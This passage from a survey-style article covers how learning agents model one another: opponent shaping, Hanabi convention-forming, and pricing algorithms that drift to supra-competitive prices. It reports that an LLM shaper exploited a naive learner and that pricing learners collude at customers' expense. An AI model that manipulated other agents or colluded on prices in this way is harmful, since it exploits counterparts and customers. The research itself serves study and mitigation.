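Against a real naive learner, the prediction would be correct. In the same calculation with one LOLA rider and one naive rider, the LOLA rider eventually advances by about 0.024 units per step while the naive rider retreats by the same amount. The LOLA rider's loss keeps falling for as long as they play. An agent that expects to meet naive learners therefore has a good reason to use LOLA, but its prediction will be wrong if the other agent has chosen LOLA for the same reason.

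The exact figures depend on the version of LOLA. Letcher and colleagues used a first-order approximation of the future loss, which gives *s* = 1.33 and a total loss of 0.89. The original 2017 rule leaves out one term of that approximation and gives *s* = 1.25 and a total loss of 0.625. The step size matters more. With the future loss calculated exactly and steps of 0.2, *s* rises to 2.11 and the total loss to 4.69. Very small steps make the error negligible but learning very slow.

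### Limiting the error or correcting it

Letcher and colleagues traced the problem to A's assumption that B's next step already responds to the change A is making, when B can't see A's new parameters until after that step. An older method called LookAhead also predicts B's naive step but treats it as something A cannot influence. With LookAhead, the riders return to *s* = 1, but A no longer shapes B's learning, and in the prisoner's dilemma LookAhead agents mostly defect.

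Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) is a compromise between LOLA and LookAhead. It reduces the shaping term when that term would push the agent too strongly against LookAhead's direction, and near points where naive learners would stop. In the tandem game, SOS agents reached an average loss of 0, while LOLA agents averaged 4/9 each. In the prisoner's dilemma, SOS agents mostly played tit-for-tat, as LOLA agents did. SOS agents still assume that the other agent is a naive learner, but the method limits how far they act on that assumption.

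Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, tried to correct the model itself. A could assume that B uses LOLA, then that B assumes A uses LOLA, and so on, but in the tandem game with a step size of 1 these corrections grow without limit. COLA instead looks for a pair of learning rules, f₁ and f₂, that satisfy two equations at once:

f₁ = −α ∇₁ L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)

f₂ = −α ∇₂ L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the agents' parameters and α is the step size. Under these equations, each agent's step must be the best small adjustment given the other agent's actual rule. Willi and colleagues trained neural networks to satisfy the equations as closely as possible.

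Consistent riders still push too hard. With a step size of 0.1, repeatedly correcting the models leads to *s* ≈ 1.17 and a total loss of 0.40.

| What each rider assumes about the other | *x* + *y* | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| It stands still (naive learning) | 1 | 0 |
| It takes a naive step that can be influenced (exact LOLA) | 1.31 | 0.82 |
| It takes a naive step that cannot be influenced (LookAhead) | 1 | 0 |
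| It uses the same rule (COLA) | 1.17 | 0.40 |

So the wrong model accounts for only about half of the loss under LOLA. Consistent riders correctly predict that the other will stay put once they have settled, and that it would back off by about 0.15 units per unit of force if pushed harder. Both therefore have a reason to push, and both lose as a result. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent rules can overshoot too, although researchers had suspected that LOLA's inconsistent assumptions caused the overshooting.

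Consistency didn't guarantee cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, COLA agents defected when the assumed step size was small, but when it was large, they learned a noisy version of tit-for-tat and came close to the best total payoff.

### Learning how the other agent learns

LOLA, SOS and COLA all calculate the other agent's learning step from its parameters and payoffs, which a competitor would normally keep private. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating the other agent's policy from its moves in the Coin Game, where an agent earns a point for any coin it collects but loses two whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time, and those that estimated the other's policy did so about 60% of the time. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

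Even with a perfect record of B's behaviour, A would be uncertain about how B will learn, because different parameters in a neural network can produce the same behaviour. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* points out that LOLA may therefore calculate different updates for opponents that act identically.

An agent can instead learn from experience how others change. Davies and colleagues trained a network on records of whole training runs to track how an opponent's behaviour develops. In a game where a defender keeps an attacker away from a target, the network predicted the attacker's actions better than a version that did not model learning. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), a method from 2022, treats the opponent's entire course of learning as one long game. The agent plays this game many times and learns which of its own behaviours lead to better returns later, so it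 needs no formula for the opponent's updates. In simple games, however, M-FOS still observes both players' policies.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement with a method called DUOS. After each match, a network uses the agent's own payoffs and a record of both players' moves to determine how to change the agent's policy. The researchers trained this network over series of 100 matches. At first, 40% of the series were against copies of itself, 40% were against naive learners, and the rest were against opponents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. They later added opponents trained to exploit it.

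DUOS had the best average score across five games in a tournament that included methods with access to their opponents' policies or parameters. It also did best when playing against itself, partly because each copy was trained in these matches on the average of both players' returns, which directly rewards cooperation. DUOS has no built-in formula for how others learn, but it learns what to expect from the opponents it trains with, so it could still misread a very different kind of learner.

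### Opponent shaping between language models

Language models also learn to defect when ordinary reinforcement learning treats the other player as part of the environment. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models on a prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. They called the moves A and B to make the models less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma. In all three games, average rewards fell to the level that greedy players earn. Agents trained this way could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that cooperated too readily.

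LOLA is impractical for models of this size because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment, which needs less computation and assumes that the other agent is more likely to choose actions that are worth more to it. When training agent A to play with agent B, the method reinforces A's actions that help B if A has recently done better than expected, and discourages them if A has done worse. Training uses B's rewards, but the finished model doesn't need them. The resulting agents cooperated and punished greedy players, and a naive learner trained against a frozen copy of one could not exploit it.

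A shaper can also use its influence to exploit a naive learner. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained pairs of agents based on gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from 2024. The naive learner saw only the previous round and updated its parameters after every 20-round episode. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five episodes, so its training rewarded it for changes it had caused in the other agent.

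Two naive learners ended up defecting against each other and earned 1 point each per round. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper earned 3.96 points and the naive learner 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, then sharply reduced its cooperation, held it steady, and finally cut most of what was left. By the end, the naive learner was cooperating with an agent that almost always defected, even though defecting would have earned it 1 point a round. It had probably almost stopped trying defection, so it had little chance to discover this. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play did not produce the same effect, which suggests that the shaper's longer training horizon was essential.

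The same method helped both agents in a stag hunt, where hunting the stag earns the most points, but only if both players choose it. Two naive learners usually hunted the hare and earned an average of 1.30 points each. When a naive learner played with a shaper, both earned 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, and its actions were single words, so the agents couldn't negotiate or explain themselves.

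Some newer language-model agents still treat the other side as fixed. The negotiator in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) imitates an opponent's average behaviour over past negotiations and uses the imitation to plan. If the opponent is changing its approach, the imitation will lag behind its current behaviour.

### Working out who the other player is during the game

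An agent can also adapt within a game through in-context learning, which means responding to what has happened so far without changing its parameters. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that in-context learning can lead to cooperation without any explicit model of how the other agent learns.

In one experiment, small recurrent networks trained by playing 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to work it out from its moves. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

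Cooperation disappeared and the agents ended up defecting against each other when Weis and colleagues told them at the start whether they faced another learner or what a program's probabilities were. The same happened when the agents trained only with other learners.

To find out why, Weis and colleagues trained the agents in stages. An agent trained only against the random programs learned to identify its opponent and adapt to it within a game. This let a new agent exploit it by behaving in ways that led the first agent to cooperate on unfair terms. The new agent averaged about 0.9 or 1.25 points a round, depending on the training method, compared with 0 for mutual defection and 1 for mutual cooperation. When two of these exploiting agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. An agent that starts a game with the information that it faces another learner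 has less need to adapt during play, which gives the other agent less opportunity to influence it.

With one of the two training methods, pairs of exploiters at first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defecting.

Weis and colleagues suggest that the result could extend to large language models, which also learn in context and train on varied data. Whether it does depends on how well such models infer an opponent's behaviour from play. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict the probabilities of an opponent's actions in hide-and-seek. The model did better when it also received a description of the opponent. Without one, the gains varied by opponent.

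## Hints in the card game Hanabi that strangers misread

Agents can misread each other's intentions even when nobody gains from exploiting or deceiving anyone. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, all players share one score, so each agent already knows its partner's goal. It still has to infer the intention behind each hint, such as whether its partner wants it to play a card or discard one. Agents that learned different codes for their hints often get this wrong.

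### How Hanabi works

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds a stack for each colour in order from 1 to 5 and scores a point for each card it adds, so the maximum is 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and sees the partner's hand but not its own.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Players may not say outright what they want. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and the team regains a token when it discards a card or completes a stack. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. In most AI research, a team that loses all three lives scores zero.

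Fully identifying a card usually takes two hints, one for colour and one for rank, and the team doesn't have enough hints to do that for every card. A two-player game allows at most 42 plays and discards, 40 before the deck runs out and one last turn for each player. A perfect game needs 25 plays, which leaves room for 17 discards. Each discard earns a hint, so with the eight starting hints and five for completed stacks, the team gets at most 30 hints for 25 cards. One hint can cover several cards, but players also save hints by using each one to convey more than its literal content. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which made the game a standard test for AI, describes an early program that treated any hinted card as playable.

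### How private conventions arise

Many Hanabi agents learn through self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. This can produce codes that no outsider would guess. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a blue hint that means "play your leftmost card". Suppose that early in training, one copy happens to play its leftmost card slightly more often after a blue hint. The other copy then scores better if it hints blue when that card is playable, which gives the first copy more reason to play the card after a blue hint. Training strengthens both habits until they form a code. Another training run may start with a different chance habit and end with a different code that works just as well.

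*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) found that agents trained with SAD, a strong self-play method, gave the same hint incompatible meanings. One agent hinted a particular colour to make its partner discard their first card. Another agent took that hint as an instruction to play its second card.

Suppose the colour is white, and call these agents A and B. The red 1 is already on the table. B's first card is another red 1, which is now useless, and its second card is the only red 5. A hints white so that B will discard the spare red 1. B plays the red 5 instead, which doesn't fit because the red stack has only reached 1. The team loses a life and can no longer complete the red stack, so its maximum score falls to 24. It has also used a hint token without getting one back from the discard. Two more mistakes like this would reduce the score to zero.

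The error can also lead to another, because players learn from each other's moves as well as from hints. If playing the second card has a special meaning in A's code, A may draw a false conclusion about its own hand.

Both agents were trying to make the hint work, and each followed its own code correctly. More trust would not have helped, because B already assumed that A had a good reason for the hint, which is why it risked a card it knew little about.

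Hu and colleagues measured the drop in score with cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play together. They trained 12 SAD agents, using four network designs and three random seeds for each, and ran 10,000 games for every pairing. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play.

### Other-Play: training across the game's symmetries

Hu and colleagues designed Other-Play to stop agents from relying on arbitrary choices that a stranger could make differently. They illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, but two strangers who each do this will match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-Play agents choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can tell apart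 from the rest.

In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable in the same way as the nine levers. There are 120 ways to rearrange five colours, and none of them changes the game. Other-Play gives each agent a random rearrangement in every training game, so that what A sees as white may be green to B. A code in which only white means "discard your first card" then fails most of the time, and the agents don't learn it. Formally, an agent with policy π₁ and a partner with policy π₂ maximise

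E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where J is the expected score, φ is a random relabelling and E_φ is the average over all relabellings.

Hu and colleagues also tested an extra training task in which agents predict whether their own cards are playable or safe to discard. The task encourages them to rely on facts about the cards.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
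| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play lowered self-play scores by at most 0.04 points, which is within the margin of error. Some private conventions remained, however. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are rearranged. The designers also have to know the game's symmetries in advance.

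Other-Play also helped with human partners. Twenty people from a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Teams kept their points even if they lost all three lives.

Cross-play tests usually pair agents trained with the same code, which might make strangers look more compatible than they are. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) checked this with 11 versions of an Other-Play program in Yokai, another cooperative game. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. So developers who agree on the method may not need to agree on every detail of the code, although the study tested only one method in one game.

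### Off-belief learning: reading hints literally

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) changes how an agent interprets its partner's past moves. Under Bayes' rule, what a hint reveals depends on how likely the partner would be to give it for each possible hand. If A hints white only when B's first card is useless, B can infer from the hint that the card is useless. An off-belief agent instead interprets the hint as if its partner had been choosing moves at random. A random player would be equally likely to give the hint for any hand that makes it true, so the agent learns only which of its cards are white.

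The agent still expects its partner to play well from now on, so it has a reason to give useful hints. A small game called Cat & Dog shows why this matters. Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob can guess which it is. A right guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the wall, or quit, which earns 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns half a point.

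Self-play agents used the light as a code. When the researchers paired agents from different runs, about half the pairs had matching codes and scored 10, and the rest scored −10. Agents trained to respond to a partner that always acts at random quit, since that partner would waste the information. Off-belief agents removed the wall and scored 5 every time.

Researchers can reintroduce conventions in a controlled way by repeating the training in levels. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as those of a level-1 agent, which shares useful facts, so the level-2 agent can infer that a hinted card probably matters. Level 3 builds on level 2, and so on. Separate training runs follow the same steps and produce nearly the same conventions.

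| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With an agent that imitates humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

In self-play, agents that read hints literally scored about three points lower than Other-Play agents with the same network. By level 4 the difference was only 0.04 points. But agents trained by other methods could still confuse an off-belief agent. The level 4 agent averaged only 14.46 points when paired with an Other-Play agent that signalled mainly through ranks.

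### Ordinary self-play catches up

A simpler method has since outperformed both. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used ordinary self-play but gave agents a larger bonus for keeping their choices random during training. Roughly speaking, a private code needs a partner that follows it reliably, so randomness makes it harder for such a code to form. After training, the agents always took the action to which their policy gave the highest probability.

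With a small bonus, two-player teams scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. A bonus five times as large raised their cross-play score to 24.45 and left their self-play score almost unchanged at 24.48. The larger bonus raised cross-play scores even more in three-player games, from 3.57 to 24.28.

This doesn't work in every game. In a version of Cat & Dog where removing the wall loses Alice 8 points, the best safe plan earns 2 points, but the agents learned to quit for 1. Bob's choices were so random during training that Alice could not count on a correct guess even after she removed the wall to show Bob the animal. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that agents could hardly learn to play.

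Two-player Hanabi is therefore close to solved for strangers trained by the same method. Human partners are harder because they bring their own conventions, and they also find each other hard to read. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), trained agents did better with unfamiliar human partners than experts with over 500 hours of experience did, although the experts were better at playing with other experts. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues built artificial partners from records of human games so that such tests would be cheaper to repeat.

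### Language models as partners

Language models can play Hanabi without training on it, but less well than experienced humans. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in teams of two to five. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for the humans, even though the models' teams kept their points after losing all three lives.

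Teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, and teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between, so their scores did not collapse as the SAD agents' had. This was only one combination of models, but it makes sense that models trained on much of the same human writing would share more conventions than agents that invented their own.

Shared habits can still lead players to misread a hint. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) paired Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.2 in a smaller version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and one life. GPT-5.2 held a yellow 1 that was useless because another yellow 1 was on the table, and a newly drawn red 1 that was playable. It already knew that the older card was a 1. Gemini hinted "1" to tell it about the new card, but the hint applied to both cards. GPT-5.2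 assumed that a partner would hint only at cards worth playing, a convention common among human players, so it played the older one. The team lost its only life and scored zero.

The models made a similar mistake in Cat & Dog. Gemini wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code but chose "light on" for cat. GPT-5.2 called "light on" for dog the natural convention. This is projection, because each model treated its own arbitrary choice as one its partner would share.

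Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs that played both roles. The programs averaged 9.75 points in self-play but −0.51 when paired with a program by a different model. Many programs put cat before dog and on before off, so they matched the cat with the light being on. Others treated off as 0 and on as 1, so they matched the cat with the light being off.

Newer models do not reliably avoid the trap. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 6% to 11% of the time, depending on how much it reasoned. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 0% to 74% and Grok 4.5's from 26% to 49%.

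A shared instruction to avoid any signal whose meaning the models could swap for an equivalent one worked better in this game. When Hayler and colleagues gave it to the models, every pairing of four models scored the safe 5 points. The instruction did not improve scores in the small Hanabi game, where models stayed well below the 7.7 points out of 9 that specially trained agents reach.

The instruction also made agents too cautious when they had time to develop a code together. In a ten-round game similar to Cat & Dog, an agent can learn what its partner's signals mean from the results. Two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 83 points without the instruction. With it, they gave up points to reveal the answer in every round and scored 50.

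## Pricing algorithms that misread their rivals

Many online sellers let algorithms set their prices, and each seller's sales depend on its rivals' prices as well as its own. When sales change, the algorithm has to work out whether customers or a rival caused the change. It may misread the rival's intention, which here means the rival's pricing rule, or how the rival will change its price and respond to a price cut. Unlike Hanabi players, who both lose points when they misread a hint, two sellers that misread each other can both make more money at their customers' expense.

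### Mistaking a rival's price rise for loyal customers

Suppose two sellers offer similar products that cost nothing to supply. Seller 1 charges p₁, seller 2 charges p₂, and seller 1's sales in each round are:

q₁ = *a* − *b*p₁ + *c*p₂

The number *a* reflects the size of the market. Seller 1 loses *b* sales when it raises its own price by 1 and gains *c* sales when seller 2 does the same. Seller 2's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. Let *a* = 10, *b* = 2 and *c* = 1.

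If both sellers know the formula and play best responses, each charges *a*/(2*b* − *c*), or 3.33. This Nash equilibrium is the competitive price. A single owner of both products would charge the joint monopoly price, *a*/(2(*b* − *c*)), or 5. Each seller earns 22.2 a round at the competitive price and 25 at the monopoly price. But a seller whose rival charges 5 can earn 28.1 by charging 3.75, so the sellers face a social dilemma.

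Now suppose seller 1 ignores seller 2 and fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales. If seller 2's price has tended to rise by *r* whenever seller 1's rose by 1, seller 1 lost *b* sales with each such rise but regained *cr* of them, so the fitted line shows a loss of only *b* − *cr*. With *r* = 0.5, seller 1 sees its sales fall by 1.5 for each unit increase in price, although they would fall by 2 if seller 2's price didn't change. Seller 1 therefore underestimates how sensitive its customers are to price. This is an attribution error, since some of those customers stayed only because seller 2 had also become more expensive.

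A seller that trusts its fitted line raises its price until the line predicts no further gain. That happens when the price multiplied by the apparent loss of sales equals current sales. If both sellers charge the same price p, the condition is (*b* − *cr*)p = *a* − *b*p + *c*p, which gives:

p = *a* / (2*b* − *c*(1 + *r*))

| Rival's co-movement *r* | Apparent loss of sales per unit of price | Price | Earnings of each seller |
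|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.33 | 22.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 24 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 25 |

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) derived the first and last rows in an appendix to *Algorithmic Collusion*. The first row shows that ignoring a rival need not raise prices. If the rival's price moves independently, its average effect changes only the height of the fitted line, so the slope is still correct.

The error can persist because the sellers don't collect the data that would expose it. At a price of 4, seller 1's line predicts that a cut to 3.5 would reduce seller 1's earnings from 24 to 23.6, so seller 1 has no reason to try it. If seller 2 stayed at 4, the cut would actually raise seller 1's earnings to 24.5.

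Light and Wang (2026) show in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* that such a seller acts as if it expected its rival to follow its price changes. In the second row, both sellers charge exactly what they would if each believed the other would match half of any increase. An algorithm with no explicit model of its rival can therefore behave as if it had a specific, mistaken one.

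### Where the error ends up

Revenue managers had suggested that a monopoly model, which ignores competitors, might still account for competition because its estimates come from data collected in a competitive market. *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) tested this idea with two sellers that repeatedly re-estimate demand and reset their prices. The result depended on which part of the demand line the sellers had to estimate.

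Suppose seller 1 knows the true slope, 2, and estimates only the height of the line. After selling q₁ units at price p₁, it calculates the height as q₁ + 2p₁, which equals 10 + p₂. This height accounts exactly for the rival's effect on sales, so seller 1 chooses the best response and prices converge to 3.33. Suppose instead that it knows the height is 10 without a rival and estimates only the slope. It calculates the slope as (10 − q₁)/p₁, which equals 1 when the two prices are the same. This slope estimate includes the rival's whole effect, and both sellers end up charging 5.

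Cooper and colleagues found that when sellers have to estimate both, prices can settle above or below the competitive level, depending on where they start. At some of these prices, both sellers earn more than they would with the correct model.

### Two algorithms that run the same experiment

Cooper's sellers never experimented deliberately. In the main paper, which appeared in 2021, Hansen and colleagues studied sellers that do. Each used an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, a standard method for learning which of several options pays best. It gives each possible price a score:

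average profit at that price + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the round number and *n* is the number of times the algorithm has tried that price. The second term is a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. The algorithm always charges the price with the highest score, and it treats any effect its rival has on its profit as random noise.

Hansen and colleagues simulated two such sellers choosing among 91 prices for 2 million rounds, with a competitive price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80. They used a refined version of the score and varied how much random noise obscured each round's profit. With the most noise, the median price was 0.47 and the sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in 3% of runs. With the least noise, the median price was 0.75 and the prices were that close in 69% of runs.

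They proved why this happens in the simplest case, with a high price, a low price and no noise. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, with the low price as defection. Each algorithm tries both prices in the first two rounds. Whichever order they choose, the two algorithms then have identical records, so they charge the same price as each other in every later round. Neither then observes what happens when one seller undercuts the other. Both observe higher profits when they charge the high price, so they charge the low price in a shrinking share of rounds.

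Random experiments broke the pattern. When both sellers used an algorithm that tried a random price 1% of the time, the median price stayed at 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. But *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), a paper on similar learners, reports that slight randomness in how UCB breaks ties may not prevent persistently high prices. It also notes that these learners need no information that a rival exists.

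Hansen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Amazon prices for 830 products. They used the flow of new reviews to judge how steady demand was for each product. Where demand was steadiest, the top two sellers' prices moved together more closely and were higher relative to other sellers' prices. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the researchers could not observe the sellers' algorithms or costs.

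### How independent experiments become correlated

Identical UCB algorithms synchronize because they follow the same rule with nearly the same data. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) showed in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* that sellers' prices can become correlated even if the sellers start with independent random experiments. Their sellers are alike and face linear demand, as in the example above. Each seller first charges random prices around some average. Then, every round, it fits a line to its own complete record and charges the price that looks best, without experimenting deliberately again.

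Suppose two sellers experiment around a price of 2.5. Their experiments are independent, so *r* is zero at first, and each correctly calculates its best response to the other's average price, (10 + 2.5)/4 = 3.125. Both raise their prices at the same time, so each seller's record contains an early period in which both prices were low and a later one in which both were higher. This makes *r* positive, so customers look less sensitive to price and each seller raises its price again. The error grows even though neither seller is reacting to the other's price.

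A joint price cut has a similar effect. If the sellers experiment with prices around 4, the first price they calculate is 3.5. Both prices fall together, which also makes *r* positive and raises the calculated price again. When *r* reaches 0.5, a price of 4 looks best, as in the table, and the sellers stay there.

Baek and colleagues proved two results for long runs:

- Prices end above the competitive level if every seller's average starting price is above its best response to the others' average, or if every seller's is below it.
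- If all sellers start around the same price and their experiments are very small, a starting price between the competitive and monopoly levels becomes permanent. From any other starting price, they reach the monopoly price, or the highest price allowed if that is lower.

With two sellers, the first result covers at least a quarter of all possible pairs of starting averages. It probably covers a larger share of the likely pairs, since sellers tend to experiment near the going market price. Larger experiments bring prices closer to the competitive level because each seller then makes more price changes that its rival doesn't match.

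Prices are less predictable in shorter runs. Baek and colleagues simulated a market with the same proportions as the example here, so their prices are converted to the same scale. The sellers experimented with prices around 3.30, just below the competitive price of 3.33, for 100 rounds. They then followed their fitted lines for 9,900 rounds. Prices stayed near the competitive level in about a quarter of the 2,500 runs and rose close to 5 in the rest.

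The researchers also simulated the rental market in central Boston, using 801 representative homes and a demand model estimated in earlier research. They treated each home as a separate seller and assumed that actual rents were competitive. A monopolist would have charged roughly 25% more. In most of the simulations, the median rent ended above the actual one, and the increases appeared within five rounds of the sellers' experiments ending. Rents stayed closest to the competitive level when sellers had experimented around that level. The simulation shows what such algorithms could do in a realistic market, but it isn't evidence that Boston's landlords use them or overcharge.

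### Why continued experiments lower prices

Wu and Zeevi's *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) studies sellers that ignore their rivals. Each seller fits a line to its own data and adds a random amount to its price in every round. If these random changes fade over time, average prices settle at levels that depend on chance. In simulations where two sellers experimented equally, most runs ended with prices above the competitive level.

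If the random changes continue at full size, prices converge to the competitive level. The estimate of *r* is the shared movement in the two prices divided by the total variation in the seller's own price. Independent changes keep adding to the total variation but not, on average, to the shared movement, so the estimate shrinks towards zero. Wu and Zeevi proved that prices converge when the random changes are large enough relative to the rivals' influence on sales. Prices also converged in 18 simulated markets where the changes were far too small to meet that condition.

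Permanent experiments cost money because the seller keeps charging prices it expects to be slightly wrong. Wu and Zeevi argue that sellers would still experiment heavily, since a seller that varies its price much more than its rivals gets an accurate estimate of the demand slope while theirs can stay biased. Sellers that include rivals' prices in their demand model learn the correct slope and earn the competitive profit without permanent experiments. Wu and Zeevi conclude that including rivals' prices is the better choice whatever the others do, and describe high prices among sellers that ignore rivals as failures to learn.

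That conclusion depends on their assumption that sellers who ignore rivals never stop experimenting. If both sellers in the example stop experimenting early, they can earn up to 25 each, compared with 22.2 if both use the correct model. Hansen and colleagues warn that firms may therefore have a joint incentive to use a wrong model, though each would still be tempted to switch to a better model and undercut the other.

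Continued experiments also fail to lower prices if sellers change their prices at the same times and in the same direction. Light and Wang write that this could happen for ordinary reasons, such as platform limits on how often software can update prices, several sellers using the same pricing service, or holiday sales that change many prices at once. When sellers see none of their rivals' prices, positively correlated experiments lead to prices above the competitive level. Showing every seller all of its rivals' prices removes the bias. Showing only some of them has less predictable effects and can push prices below the competitive level.

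### Algorithms that punish price cuts

Sellers that can see rivals' prices can also respond to them. Wu and Zeevi's better-informed sellers don't exploit this, because they maximise only the next round's revenue. An algorithm that also counts revenue from later rounds can learn to keep prices high by punishing rivals that cut theirs.

In the best-known demonstration, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let several Q-learning algorithms compete in a simulated market. Such algorithms estimate by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation, counting later rewards as well as immediate ones. Without communicating, the competing algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. According to a 2021 survey by Hansen, Misra and Pai, *Collusive Outcomes via Pricing Algorithms*, they responded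 to undercutting with a price war and then gradually returned to high prices, although nobody had programmed them to do this.

In the earlier example, a seller that cuts its price from 5 to 3.75 gains 3.1 in that round. If the rival then punishes the cut by charging 3.33 for two rounds, the first seller's best response is to match that price, and it earns 2.8 less per round than it would have by staying at 5. The cut loses money overall, so a seller that correctly predicts the punishment has a good reason to keep its price high.

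Researchers disagree about how often high prices come from a learned strategy of this kind. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes algorithms that learn something like tit-for-tat from those that reach high prices through statistical mistakes. Baek and colleagues point out that Calvano's result depends on careful choices about what the algorithms remember, how heavily they weight future rewards and how often they experiment. They also describe work by Banchio and Mantegazza in which simple learners keep cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma because their estimates of each action's value become linked. The effect can disappear when the learning rates change.

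Researchers can test why an algorithm keeps its price high by forcing it to cut the price and watching how its rival responds. If the rival keeps its own price high and the cut is profitable, the first algorithm had failed to discover a profitable move. If the rival retaliates and the cut loses money, the high price was a sensible response to the rival's rule. The price war that Calvano and colleagues observed supports the second explanation, but the first would remain possible if the retaliation were too weak to make the cut unprofitable.

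The best way to lower prices depends on why the algorithms keep them high. More random experiments can correct a failure to learn, but they won't remove a threat of retaliation that really does make price cuts unprofitable. Hiding rivals' prices from the algorithms prevents them from punishing specific price cuts, but it also makes the omitted-rival error possible.

Evidence from real markets suggests that algorithms can weaken competition, though it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), profit margins at German petrol stations rose in local markets with two competitors after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Stations without local competitors saw no change, according to the survey by Hansen and colleagues. If the software had only helped stations judge what their customers would pay, margins should have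 risen there too.

### Price wars that start by chance

Punishment is harder to use when sellers can't see each other's prices. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed firms that have to infer cheating from the market price. Each firm chooses how much to produce and sees only that price, which may fall because a rival produced too much or because demand was weak. If the price drops below a set level, all the firms compete normally for a fixed period before restricting output again.

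The same logic applies if the two sellers in the example give secret discounts. Both charge 5 and sell 5 units each. If seller 2 secretly cuts its price to 3.75, seller 1's sales fall to 3.75. They would also fall to 3.75 if seller 2 kept its price at 5 and a slump reduced *a* from 10 to 8.75, so seller 1 can't tell from its sales alone which has happened.

Suppose the sellers respond to any fall in sales by charging 3.33 for the next two rounds. If a slump occurs in one round in ten, they cooperate for ten rounds on average before a price war begins. Overall, they spend about one round in six in price wars, even though neither has cheated.

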